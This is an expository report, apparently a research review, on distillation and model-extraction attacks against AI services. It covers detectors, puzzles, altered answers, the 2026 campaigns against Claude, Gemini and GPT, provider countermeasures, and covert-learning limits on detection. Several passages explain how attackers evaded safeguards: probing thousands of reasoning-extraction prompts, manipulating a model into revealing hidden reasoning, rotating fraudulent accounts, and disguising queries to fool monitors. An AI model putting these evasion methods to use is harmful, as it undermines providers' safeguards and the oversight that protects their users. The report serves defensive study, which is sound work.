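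A single-query detector can withhold the answer to the query it flags, and Hanzlik and colleagues proposed using this to stop an attack at its first crafted image. But when a detector misses some queries, an attacker can make up for the refusals by sending more. The bird detector let through 7% of attacking photographs, so an attacker who wanted 30,000 answers would have to send about 430,000 photographs. Those that got through would probably be the most like birds, which are also the most useful for training.

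Suspending the account also cuts off queries the detector would have missed, though an honest customer loses much more from a mistaken suspension than from one refused query. A well-organised attacker will have other accounts ready. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) warn in a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies that distillation campaigns switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. The simulation in *Inference-Layer Security* assumes that sophisticated campaigns shift the lost traffic to their remaining accounts, each of which can become up to three times as active.

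To stop such a campaign, the provider has to find the remaining accounts quickly. Khilar identifies them by when requests arrive and answers finish, because accounts that share one piece of software tend to take turns. Given 20% of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest among all accounts within 20 minutes, with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several common ways of dividing requests between accounts. However, a company that spreads its own work over several accounts leaves the same pattern, so a match alone doesn't justify a suspension.

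### Making suspicious queries expensive

A service can also answer suspicious queries but make the answers harder to get. Dziedzic and colleagues do this with proof of work, which requires the user's computer to solve a puzzle before the server releases an answer. The user must find a suffix that, when added to a given string, produces a hash (a scrambled code) beginning with k zero bits. This takes about 2ᵏ tries, so each extra zero doubles the expected work, while the server can check the solution with a single calculation.

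The server sets k separately for each user:

1. The defender trains 50 to 250 models on its own training data and has them all classify each query. The more they disagree, the more the answer reveals about the data, and the higher the query's cost.
2. The server adds up each user's costs and compares the total with what a typical honest user would have reached after the same number of queries.
3. The required solving time grows exponentially with the difference, and the server chooses k to match.

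The results for the CIFAR-10 classifier were:

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | – |
| MixMatch, pictures of the right kind | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Knockoff Nets | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated images | 20,000,000 | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

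The puzzles made the Knockoff attack 174 times slower but barely affected the MixMatch attacker, who made the best copy. The models agree on familiar pictures whoever sends them, so this method, like detectors that look for out-of-domain inputs, misses attackers who use them. Even the Knockoff attacker only had to wait a day, which is little processor time for a working classifier.

The main advantage of slowing answers rather than refusing them is that mistakes do less harm. An honest user with unusual pictures still gets correct answers and can see why they are slow, although the delay could become very long if the pictures stay unusual. An attacker could keep each account's total low by dividing the queries among fake accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest countering this by setting the delay for each query separately, but they did not test it.

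### Giving wrong answers to suspicious queries

Slower answers are still correct, so they still train a good copy. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, instead give wrong answers to suspicious queries. They treat a query as suspicious when the protected model is unsure about it. If m is the highest probability that the model f assigns to any class, the service returns

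y = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000·(m − t)))

Here t is a threshold for m, and g is a second model that Kariyappa and Qureshi trained to give low probability to the correct class. Because of the factor of 1,000, g's share of the answer rises from less than 0.01% when m is 0.01 above t to more than 99.99% when m is 0.01 below t.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. On a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, the attacker's copy was only 14.3% accurate, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defence that altered every answer. But this setting also reduced the protected model's accuracy for honest users from 98.2% to 91.1%. With gentler settings, they report that the copy lost up to 40% of its accuracy, while the protected model lost less than 0.5% for honest users.

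Kariyappa and Qureshi's method relies on the observation that existing attacks send out-of-domain queries, but the MixMatch attack does not. An attacker could also discard the low-confidence answers and train on the rest. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the attacker would need many more queries, and that the service could make g's answers look as confident as f's.

### Should the attacker know about the alarm?

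An attacker who is refused, suspended or given a puzzle learns that they have been detected. Each refusal also gives the attacker a label from the detector. With enough labels, the attacker can train an imitation of the detector and choose queries that pass it. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *Antidistillation is Cheap* that a blocked attacker changes accounts, whereas one who receives altered answers keeps paying for data and discovers the problem only after training on it.

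In their September 2026 advisory, the three US agencies also recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to reduce what attackers gain. But they report that attackers evaluate the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures, so the changes may not stay secret. An attacker could send some of the same questions from an account that the provider hasn't flagged and compare the answers.

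Ngo and Chattopadhyay's method changes the style of a language model's reasoning. They asked Gemma 3 12B to solve 200 problems normally and again in each of four styles, such as using heavy jargon or making a false start and later correcting it. For each style, they computed a vector, which is the average difference between the model's internal activations when it used that style and when it solved the problems normally. When a detector flags a user, the service adds one of these vectors to the activations while the model writes, and varies the style from one request to the next. The final answers mostly stay correct. On two sets of maths problems, student models trained on the altered text scored about 6% to 12% lower than those trained on normal text.

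The paper assumes a working detector. To imitate one that misses some queries, the researchers altered only part of the training text. Student models did clearly worse when at least 75% of the text was altered, but about as well as normal when 50% or less was. If early and late answers are equally useful, the alarm would have to come before the attacker had collected about a quarter of the data for altering the rest to clearly work. If it came at the halfway point, altering the remaining answers would have almost no effect, while refusing the remaining queries would still halve the attacker's dataset.

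Attackers can also clean the data. Ngo and Chattopadhyay had another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrite the altered solutions in a plain, consistent style, without telling it about the four styles used. Student models learned well from the rewritten text. Three of the styles even became easier to learn from, apparently because their longer solutions contained more detail.

How well such defences seem to work depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. Libon and colleagues therefore want every test to state how many queries the attacker can send, how many different prompts the attacker has, and what the service's interface permits. They demonstrate the problem using antidistillation sampling, which steers a model towards words that should make its text worse for training a student model. In the original test, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by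 20%.

That test assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answers as received. Libon and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by deleting repeated passages. At the defence's three mildest settings, sending twice as many queries as there were prompts recovered nearly all of it. Starting each answer with the word "First" helped further when the interface allowed it. With that opening and enough queries, the defence had almost no effect at any setting that kept the teacher reasonably accurate. A test of a detector also has to state how many unaltered answers the attacker gets before the alarm and whether a new account restarts the count.

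Honest users have the most to lose if the service secretly alters its answers. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 sessions, about 1,000 of the 1,095 flagged sessions were honest. Those users could appeal a refusal or go elsewhere, but if the service altered its answers, they would get worse ones and have no reason to complain. If the service changed only the style, the result might just be a confusing explanation, though Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the harm to wrongly flagged users for future work. Deliberate misinformation could be much worse. Atli and colleagues tested a detector for retina scans that had a false positive rate of 1%, so one patient in a hundred could receive a deliberately wrong diagnosis.

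Subtle changes to the answers may not hinder the attacker much. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) altered a teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts in nine ways and trained a student on each version. The student solved 67.8% of a set of competition maths problems when trained on unaltered answers, and 69.4% when trained on thoroughly paraphrased ones. Replacing up to 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones had little effect on maths or programming, though it made the student somewhat worse at conversation. Removing the reasoning and leaving only the final answers was the one change that worked well, cutting the maths score to 31.4%. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, so other pairs might behave differently.

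A service could remove the reasoning without deceiving anyone by giving flagged users only final answers, telling them so and letting them appeal. This would avoid most of the harm of secret alterations while withholding what a distiller values most, but it would protect only some skills. In Jiang's test, the student model learned to program just as well without the explanations, because the code itself contained enough to learn from.

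## What do providers of large language models detect and refuse?

Large providers hide their models' full reasoning from customers and usually show a summary instead. Many of the extraction campaigns they reported in 2026 were attempts to recover this hidden reasoning. Others collected ordinary answers, and the largest campaign sent far more queries than any of the experiments described so far. Providers run detectors for both kinds of campaign but publish little about how well the detectors work.

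### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores that can be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

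Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, called "transfer stations", which resell access to American models. These services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and some use login keys stolen from legitimate customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to the online journal Just Security.

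Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks, and Google inferred that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributes the extraction attempts it has seen to private companies and researchers around the world.

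In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba and over 23 million from Moonshot between May and July, and over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Counts over shorter periods for Zhipu and Xiaomi bring the total to about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection. The total also includes exchanges that were not training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already extracted.

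In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic's reports don't mention. According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

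OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a smaller operation aimed at hidden reasoning. The attackers manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. According to Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign.

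These reports make it possible to work out roughly how many queries each account sent:

| Campaign | Queries | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, Anthropic's February count | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 in a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 in 20 days |
| Moonshot, one network over ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 in ten days |
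| OpenAI's campaign, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in two days |

Alibaba's accounts sent enough queries for a sequence detector to assess each one separately, but the users in OpenAI's campaign did not. Four prompts from one user would give PRADA or the MMD text detector almost no information. Yet 16,000 reasoning traces would be sixteen times as many as the s1 model was trained on.

### Who was responsible?

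The accused companies have said little in public. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's report, but the article includes no reply. In July 2026, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. The Chinese government rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

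Some outside researchers also doubted the distillation claims. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes several who pointed to a lack of evidence and some who credited the model's own technical innovations. OpenAI later linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that its report gave no technical evidence for this, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons".

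Anthropic explains its attributions in more detail. It matched network addresses and request metadata, and in Moonshot's case the metadata fitted the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services. Outsiders can't check any of this without the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the campaigns in its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported.

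The dispute is mostly about who ran the campaigns and how much the campaigns contributed to the operators' models. A provider can refuse a suspicious request without settling either question. But attribution helps with enforcement, because a provider that traces many accounts to one organisation can ban them together.

### Content, patterns and account data

Some requests are suspicious because of their content. Customers seldom need the model's hidden reasoning word for word, so a request to reveal it is a warning sign even from a new account. Requests to make up the reasoning are harder to judge. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data without revealing the hidden reasoning. A teacher preparing a worked example might make a similar request. Anthropic said in February that it had built a detector for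 this kind of prompting.

Attackers can also search for wording that a content detector misses. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Even a detector that stopped 99.9% of them would have missed about 12. Anthropic's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the attacker used those in a larger attack.

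Other requests are suspicious only in bulk. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it saw repeatedly, that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights grounded in real data and supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". An honest analyst could have written it, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

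Repetition alone wouldn't be enough evidence of extraction, because a business that builds a product on Claude may send the same instructions with every request, millions of times. But those requests normally come from one account, and hundreds of unrelated customers rarely write nearly the same prompt. If 50,000 variations came from 500 accounts, each account would have sent only 100, and none would stand out until the provider compared prompts across accounts.

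Both narrow and broad ranges of topics can indicate extraction. Anthropic lists heavy traffic in a few areas as a hallmark of distillation, while Google inferred its attacker's purpose from the breadth of the questions. A detector that flags only narrow traffic could miss an attacker who wants general reasoning. Timing is another clue. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, which suggested to Anthropic that one system was dividing the work among them.

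Account data can expose a campaign whatever its prompts look like. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections to hide its origin. The three US agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. Some of the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which would produce some of these signs.

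Such clues also have innocent explanations. A company may pay for many employees' accounts with one card, and a new customer may have a large job to finish. Attackers can also reach a model through third-party services that combine access to several providers. The agencies warn that these services automatically obscure information about the user, so the provider may see only the service.

Account data matters most when the prompts come from real users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Because ordinary people had written the prompts, their content did not reveal the extraction. DeepSeek used a similar arrangement for some customers, and the material both companies forwarded included confidential data whose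 owners probably did not know it was reaching Anthropic.

Anthropic uses account data to restrict access as well as to find campaigns. In February, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that attackers most often exploited. By September, it could demand proof of identity when its systems detected possible resale or use from an unsupported country, and it banned the accounts of users who didn't provide it. These checks can stop an account before it sends a probing query, but they also require honest customers to submit personal documents.

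### Why reasoning is the target

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate particularly good solutions to problems (CNAS, 2026). If they use traces from a stronger model as the solutions, they don't have to pay experts to write them. Anthropic says Alibaba used the traces it harvested to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic tested how useful reasoning traces are to a distiller by training models on those of Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full traces solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One trained on summaries of the traces solved 71.8%, which is lower but still most of the problems.

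Jiang's experiment, by contrast, found that a student could learn programming just as well from finished code without the explanations. The kind of task may explain the difference. Repairing an existing program involves many decisions about where to look and what to try, and the finished code doesn't record them all.

Reasoning learned from harvested exchanges can also be applied to other subjects. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. A provider therefore can't protect a sensitive skill just by refusing questions about it.

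### Restricting access to the reasoning

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) describes the company's most detailed response so far. Part of it limits what customers can do with the hidden reasoning and doesn't depend on detecting anyone.

The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, even though the customer can't read it. Claude therefore returns an encrypted reference, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so that the service can look up the original text. Several campaigns misused these references to make Claude write the reasoning out. Anthropic closed off some of the ways of doing this:

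- API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning. This restriction, which Anthropic calls "preserved thinking", applies to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.
- Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, so an attacker can't take it to a model with weaker safeguards.
- Only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so one account can't pass it to another organisation's account.

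A fixed rule of this kind has no false positive rate because it does not classify users as suspicious. It still inconveniences honest users, and Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to update their software. The restriction on editing also exempts older accounts, so an attacker with a key stolen from a long-standing customer would presumably escape it.

Hiding the reasoning also makes detection easier. If a service showed its reasoning with every answer, a distiller could collect it by asking ordinary questions. Once the service hides it, the distiller has to ask for it in some way, which honest customers rarely do, so a detector can flag the attempt from the content of a single query. Hiding the reasoning doesn't help identify distillers who are satisfied with summaries and final answers.

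### The two-stage classifier

Anthropic's classifier looks for and blocks attempts to recover hidden reasoning. It works in two stages, which can reduce wrongful refusals. According to 许, it protects Anthropic's main commercial models and has stopped several new methods, including requests to restate earlier reasoning in a different form.

Anthropic says the false positive rate is below 0.1%, which 许 describes as close to that of the company's safeguards against biological weapons. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) specifies whether the rate is a share of requests, conversations or accounts.

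The handling of blocked requests has changed at least once. When Fable 5 launched in June, the documentation quoted by Willison implied that a request flagged as distillation went to a different model, so an honest user would still have received an answer. According to Radar Digital, under the October measures customers can be charged for a blocked request without getting a response from the model.

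### Limits, bans and charges

If a provider only blocks individual requests, an attacker can keep trying, as the company with 12,000 techniques did. Accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning therefore face tighter usage limits and may be banned. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, 3,500 accounts would have sent about 250,000 requests in two hours.

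When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were using the same proxy networks. When companies share a network, finding one company's accounts can lead the provider to another's.

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, including those blocked as distillation, but only where the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. An attacker who tests thousands of techniques now pays for the failures as well as the successes. A well-funded company may not mind the charge, particularly if it pays with stolen cards.

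Honest customers also pay when their requests are wrongly blocked. This would add little to the average customer's bill, but a customer whose normal work resembles extraction could pay repeatedly for refused requests. The rule at least prevents Anthropic from charging for refusals by a safeguard that often makes mistakes.

Judging by its public statements, OpenAI relied less on new classifiers to respond to the July campaign against it. It banned the accounts involved, tightened controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, and expanded monitoring of network traffic. It also fixed the bug that let users carry protected reasoning from one conversation into another. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, after the campaign ended, which suggests that other attackers could have found it too. OpenAI says other companies' models have the same vulnerability, and it has shared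 information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Fixing such a bug stops every account from using it, including accounts that no detector has flagged. An attacker who loses an account can repeat the same method from another one, but after a fix they need a new method.

Google gives fewer details. It disables accounts and may take legal action, and it says it has real-time defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. The agencies similarly advise altering answers for suspected distillers. Google doesn't say how it changes the answers or how often honest users receive the changed ones.

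### The 90 to 99% fall

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new methods reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes a more specific claim, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure therefore measures how much hidden reasoning distillers obtain, not how many ordinary answers they still collect or how good their models become.

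The figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of the reasoning extracted on its platform by distillers it has identified. Radar Digital points out that nobody has measured it independently. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and an outside auditor with the same logs would have the same limitation. If an attacker switched to a method that Anthropic's systems missed, the estimate would fall just as it would if the attacker had given up.

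The fall also can't be attributed to the classifier alone, because Anthropic introduced its measures at different times and the October figure reflects the access restrictions, the classifier and the bans together. Some attackers may have switched to other models. Anthropic reported in September that Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

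Even a 99% reduction can leave a useful amount of data. If Alibaba had obtained one reasoning trace from each of its 151 million exchanges, a 90% reduction would leave about 15 million and a 99% reduction about 1.5 million. These figures are hypothetical, since many exchanges will have yielded nothing useful, but s1 shows that 1,000 well-chosen traces can be useful. The reduction would hinder a company that needs millions of varied examples more than one that wants to teach a model a narrow skill.

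Anthropic says it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around its full set of defences, and it doesn't know how long the reduction will last. It also says the measures cost it meaningful revenue, because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider that does nothing keeps their money and avoids the expense of a defence. If other providers make that choice, attackers can use their models instead.

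### Missing test results

None of these figures shows what share of extraction attempts the detectors catch. Google's February report and Anthropic's February and September reports give no error rates for their distillation detectors. For the October classifier, 许 and Radar Digital report a false positive rate, but it means little without a true positive rate, which they do not give.

Neither account describes the test set behind the 0.1% figure. In a sample of all traffic, most requests would have nothing to do with reasoning, and almost any classifier would pass them. A harder test would use requests from developers who debug AI agents, teachers who ask for worked solutions and researchers who study how models reason.

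Anthropic has published more complete results for another detector. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed. They still show how much the detector catches at a given false positive rate, and Anthropic could publish them without revealing the instructions it gives the model.

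Measuring how well a distillation detector works is harder because a provider knows only about the campaigns it has found. For example, the "less than two hours" that Anthropic gives for many bans covers only campaigns that ended in a ban. To measure detection more fully, a provider could have its own staff run extraction campaigns from accounts that the detection team doesn't know about, then count how many were caught and how many answers each collected before it was caught.

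The reports also don't show how many honest customers lost their accounts. Anthropic's appeal figures combine bans of every kind, and the latest figures described above end in December 2025, before the campaigns that led to the new defences. Anthropic has since banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation. Without the number of appeals and reversals in that group, nobody outside the company can tell whether wrongful bans are rare or the affected customers simply left.

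## Which extraction campaigns escape detection from queries alone?

Several of the 2026 campaigns were discovered because the accounts shared payment methods, proxy networks or nearly identical prompts. If an attacker avoids such links, the provider has only the queries to examine, and no detector can find every campaign from queries alone.

### Honest groups that behave like a campaign

From queries alone, a detector can't separate probing queries from benign ones with the same distribution. It also can't tell colluding accounts from an honest group if the two groups' queries have the same joint distribution, including how queries overlap between accounts.

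The attacker doesn't even have to imitate typical traffic. It is enough to resemble an honest group that turns up now and then, such as hundreds of students with the same homework deadline, or a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. Khilar proves a limit for this case. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share p of weeks, and the detector raises a false alarm in at most a share a of weeks without a campaign. Then

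chance of detecting the campaign ≤ a / p

With a = 1% and p = 5%, the chance of detecting the campaign is at most 20%. In 10,000 weeks without a campaign, the detector may raise 100 false alarms in total, and the honest group appears in 500 of the weeks. Even if all 100 alarms fell in those 500 weeks, the detector would flag only 20% of those weeks. A week with the campaign looks just like one of the 500, so the detector flags it no more often.

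If the honest group appeared every week, the limit would be 1%, the same as the false alarm rate. If it appeared in fewer than 1% of weeks, the formula would give more than 100%, so it would set no limit. The proof assumes that the campaign's queries match the group's perfectly and that the group's queries don't depend on what everyone else sends that week. Few campaigns would match an honest group so closely, but a better algorithm wouldn't help detect one that did.

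Companies that forward their own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, may come closest to escaping detection. Khilar calls these relays the hard case because they have an unlimited supply of prompts from real users. A relay's traffic could still differ from an ordinary user's. An account that mixes several customers' conversations might change subject more often than one person would, and a relay that forwards only the most valuable requests would look unusually specialised. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so nobody knows how much these differences would help a detector.

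Even perfect imitation of individual users leaves one clue, which is how many of them there are. In the chat logs that Khilar used, about 0.25% of each week's accounts belonged to users interested in maths. A service with 100,000 active accounts would therefore have about 250 of them, and chance alone would move that number by about 16 from week to week. If each colluding account imitates one such user, an ideal test can detect the campaign over w weeks only if it has more than about

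K = √(2 · A · q · ln(1/a) / (w · (1 − q)))

accounts, where A is the number of active accounts and q the share of honest users of that type. With A = 100,000, q = 0.25%, a = 1% and w = 12, K is about 14. The attacker can hide so few accounts because honest maths users are rare. A campaign that imitated a more common type of user could hide more.

### Crafted queries that look random

An attacker who imitates honest users usually learns less, because crafted queries can reveal more than ordinary ones. With cryptography, the attacker can sometimes avoid this loss by crafting queries that look random to everyone else.

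*Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) works out the theory. In one of its examples, a drug company pays an outside laboratory to test molecules but doesn't want the laboratory to discover what the company is looking for. In an extraction attack, the attacker is in the drug company's position and the provider is in the laboratory's.

A covert learning algorithm chooses its queries to an unknown function and has to meet two conditions:

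- **Learning.** With high probability, it produces a model almost as accurate as the best one of the type it is looking for.
- **Privacy.** An efficient program that sees only random inputs and their answers, and doesn't know what the learner wants, can produce a fake record of the queries and answers. No efficient test can tell the fake record from the real one.

An observer who sees all the covert queries and their answers learns no more than some random examples would have revealed. A detector is such an observer, so if it lets honest clients send random inputs, it will almost always let covert queries through too.

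Covert learning, which disguises chosen queries as random ones, is useful only when a model is hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen queries. Forty-one ordinary customer records can be enough to extract a logistic regression, so an attacker doesn't need to disguise those queries.

Parity functions with noise are a simple example. A parity function has a secret string k of n bits. Given an input of n bits, it returns 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in the positions that k marks, and 0 otherwise. If the answers are correct, linear algebra recovers k from n independent examples, much as it does the parameters of a logistic regression. If a small share of the answers are flipped at random, solving the equations combines the errors and the method fails. This problem is called learning parity with noise (LPN), and cryptographers have built encryption on the assumption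 that no efficient algorithm solves it.

Canetti and Karchmer hide queries by using a property of parity functions:

f(q ⊕ m) = f(q) ⊕ f(m)

where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying. The learner wants the answer to q but sends q ⊕ m, where m is a mask, then removes the mask's effect from the answer. The masks are themselves built from an LPN problem that only the learner has the key to. To anyone else, the masked queries look like random bits, and telling the difference would require solving LPN.

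They prove that covert learning is possible in these cases:

| What the learner recovers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| A parity function with noisy answers | LPN is hard even when the share of flipped answers is only 1/√n |
| The parities of a few inputs that best match any yes-or-no function | LPN is hard even for algorithms given subexponential time |
| For any yes-or-no function, a model nearly as accurate as the best small decision tree, however good or poor that tree is | The same |
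| A function that depends on only a few of its inputs | Nothing about LPN, but the learner has examples that the observer hasn't seen |

A decision tree reaches its answer by applying a series of tests to the input, and it is "small" if its size grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For trees, the learner combines many answers because the mask adds too much noise to decode each one separately. In the last case the privacy is perfect, so even an observer with unlimited computing power learns nothing. That result may be relevant to a detector that judges accounts one at a time, since the detector has no access to what the attacker learned through other accounts.

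A later theorem, from 2023, extends the argument to all efficient defences that judge clients by the distribution of their queries. For models that a small decision tree can compute, no such defence can both let honest clients use the model freely and stop attackers before they reverse-engineer it, unless the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem is easier than cryptographers believe. The attack used in the proof chooses all its queries in advance and needs no knowledge of the detector.

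Covert queries defeat detection for small decision trees because they look like random examples but reveal much more. A detector that forces attackers to send benign-looking queries therefore doesn't always limit them to what random examples would teach them, which for some models is provably too little for extraction.

The theorem is much less informative about photographs and text. The disguised queries for decision trees look like strings of independent random bits, which would be static as an image and gibberish as text, so a detector of unusual inputs could refuse them without affecting many customers. The 2023 work also covers some inputs whose features aren't evenly distributed, but only for functions that depend on very few features. The features must also be independent of one another, and neighbouring pixels and words are not. The theory fits best when the input to a service is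 a form with many unrelated yes-or-no fields. It doesn't cover defences that use account data or change the answers.

In *Covert Quantum Learning*, Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) have since developed covert learning for quantum data without assuming that any problem is computationally hard.

### A monitor for accounts that move together

Khilar compared the theory with real traffic by hiding simulated campaigns in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The data identify users only by a scrambled network address, so Khilar treated each address as an account. Khilar developed and tested the monitor on about a million English messages from April 2023 to April 2024, using the last 24 weeks for testing.

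Each campaign used 50 colluding accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none sent more than a typical honest user. The colluding accounts replaced 50 honest ones in samples of up to 364 accounts from the same week. The simplest campaign sent maths problems from MetaMathQA, a public dataset for training language models.

The most robust version of the monitor, which Khilar calls hollowed selection, works as follows:

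1. A sentence encoder turns each query into a vector. The monitor condenses an account's vectors into a fingerprint, a list of numbers that grow larger when the account keeps returning to the same subjects.
2. It subtracts what the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would have produced and rescales the result. This gives the account's deviation from recent traffic.
3. It subtracts the week's average deviation, so that a subject in the news doesn't make everyone look suspicious. Let y_a and y_b be what remains for accounts a and b. For each pair, the monitor computes

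 R_ab = (y_a · y_b) / (‖y_a‖ · ‖y_b‖)

 which is 1 if the two accounts deviate in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated.
4. It uses the table of all these values to select the group of accounts that most strongly share a direction. (These are the fewest accounts that carry half the weight of the table's leading eigenvector.)
5. It scores the group as ln(S_broad) − ln(S_narrow). S_broad measures how much the group's queries concentrate on the same broad subjects, and S_narrow how much they cluster as near-duplicates. Accounts that share a subject without repeating one another score highest.
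6. It raises the alarm if the score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores from earlier weeks.

Comparing directions makes the monitor harder to evade by dilution. Suppose a colluding account's deviation is (6, 8), which has length 10. If the attacker replaces half of the account's queries with ordinary ones, the deviation shrinks to about (3, 4), which has length 5 but points the same way, so R_ab stays the same. In practice, the ordinary queries also add random variation, which makes the direction noisier.

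### Results on 17 untouched weeks

Khilar had adjusted the monitor repeatedly after seeing results on the same 24 weeks, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. The final test therefore used 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not been used in the design. Khilar fixed the whole procedure beforehand, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the test once. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised none on the same traffic without it.

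The evaluation included two other versions of the monitor. The two-scale test also uses the size of each account's deviation to select a group. Multi-outlier selection scores up to 20 groups and keeps the highest score.

| | Hollowed selection | Two-scale test | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Maths problems from the dataset | 100% | 86% | 97% |
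| Half maths problems, half ordinary prompts | 57% | 0% | 0% |
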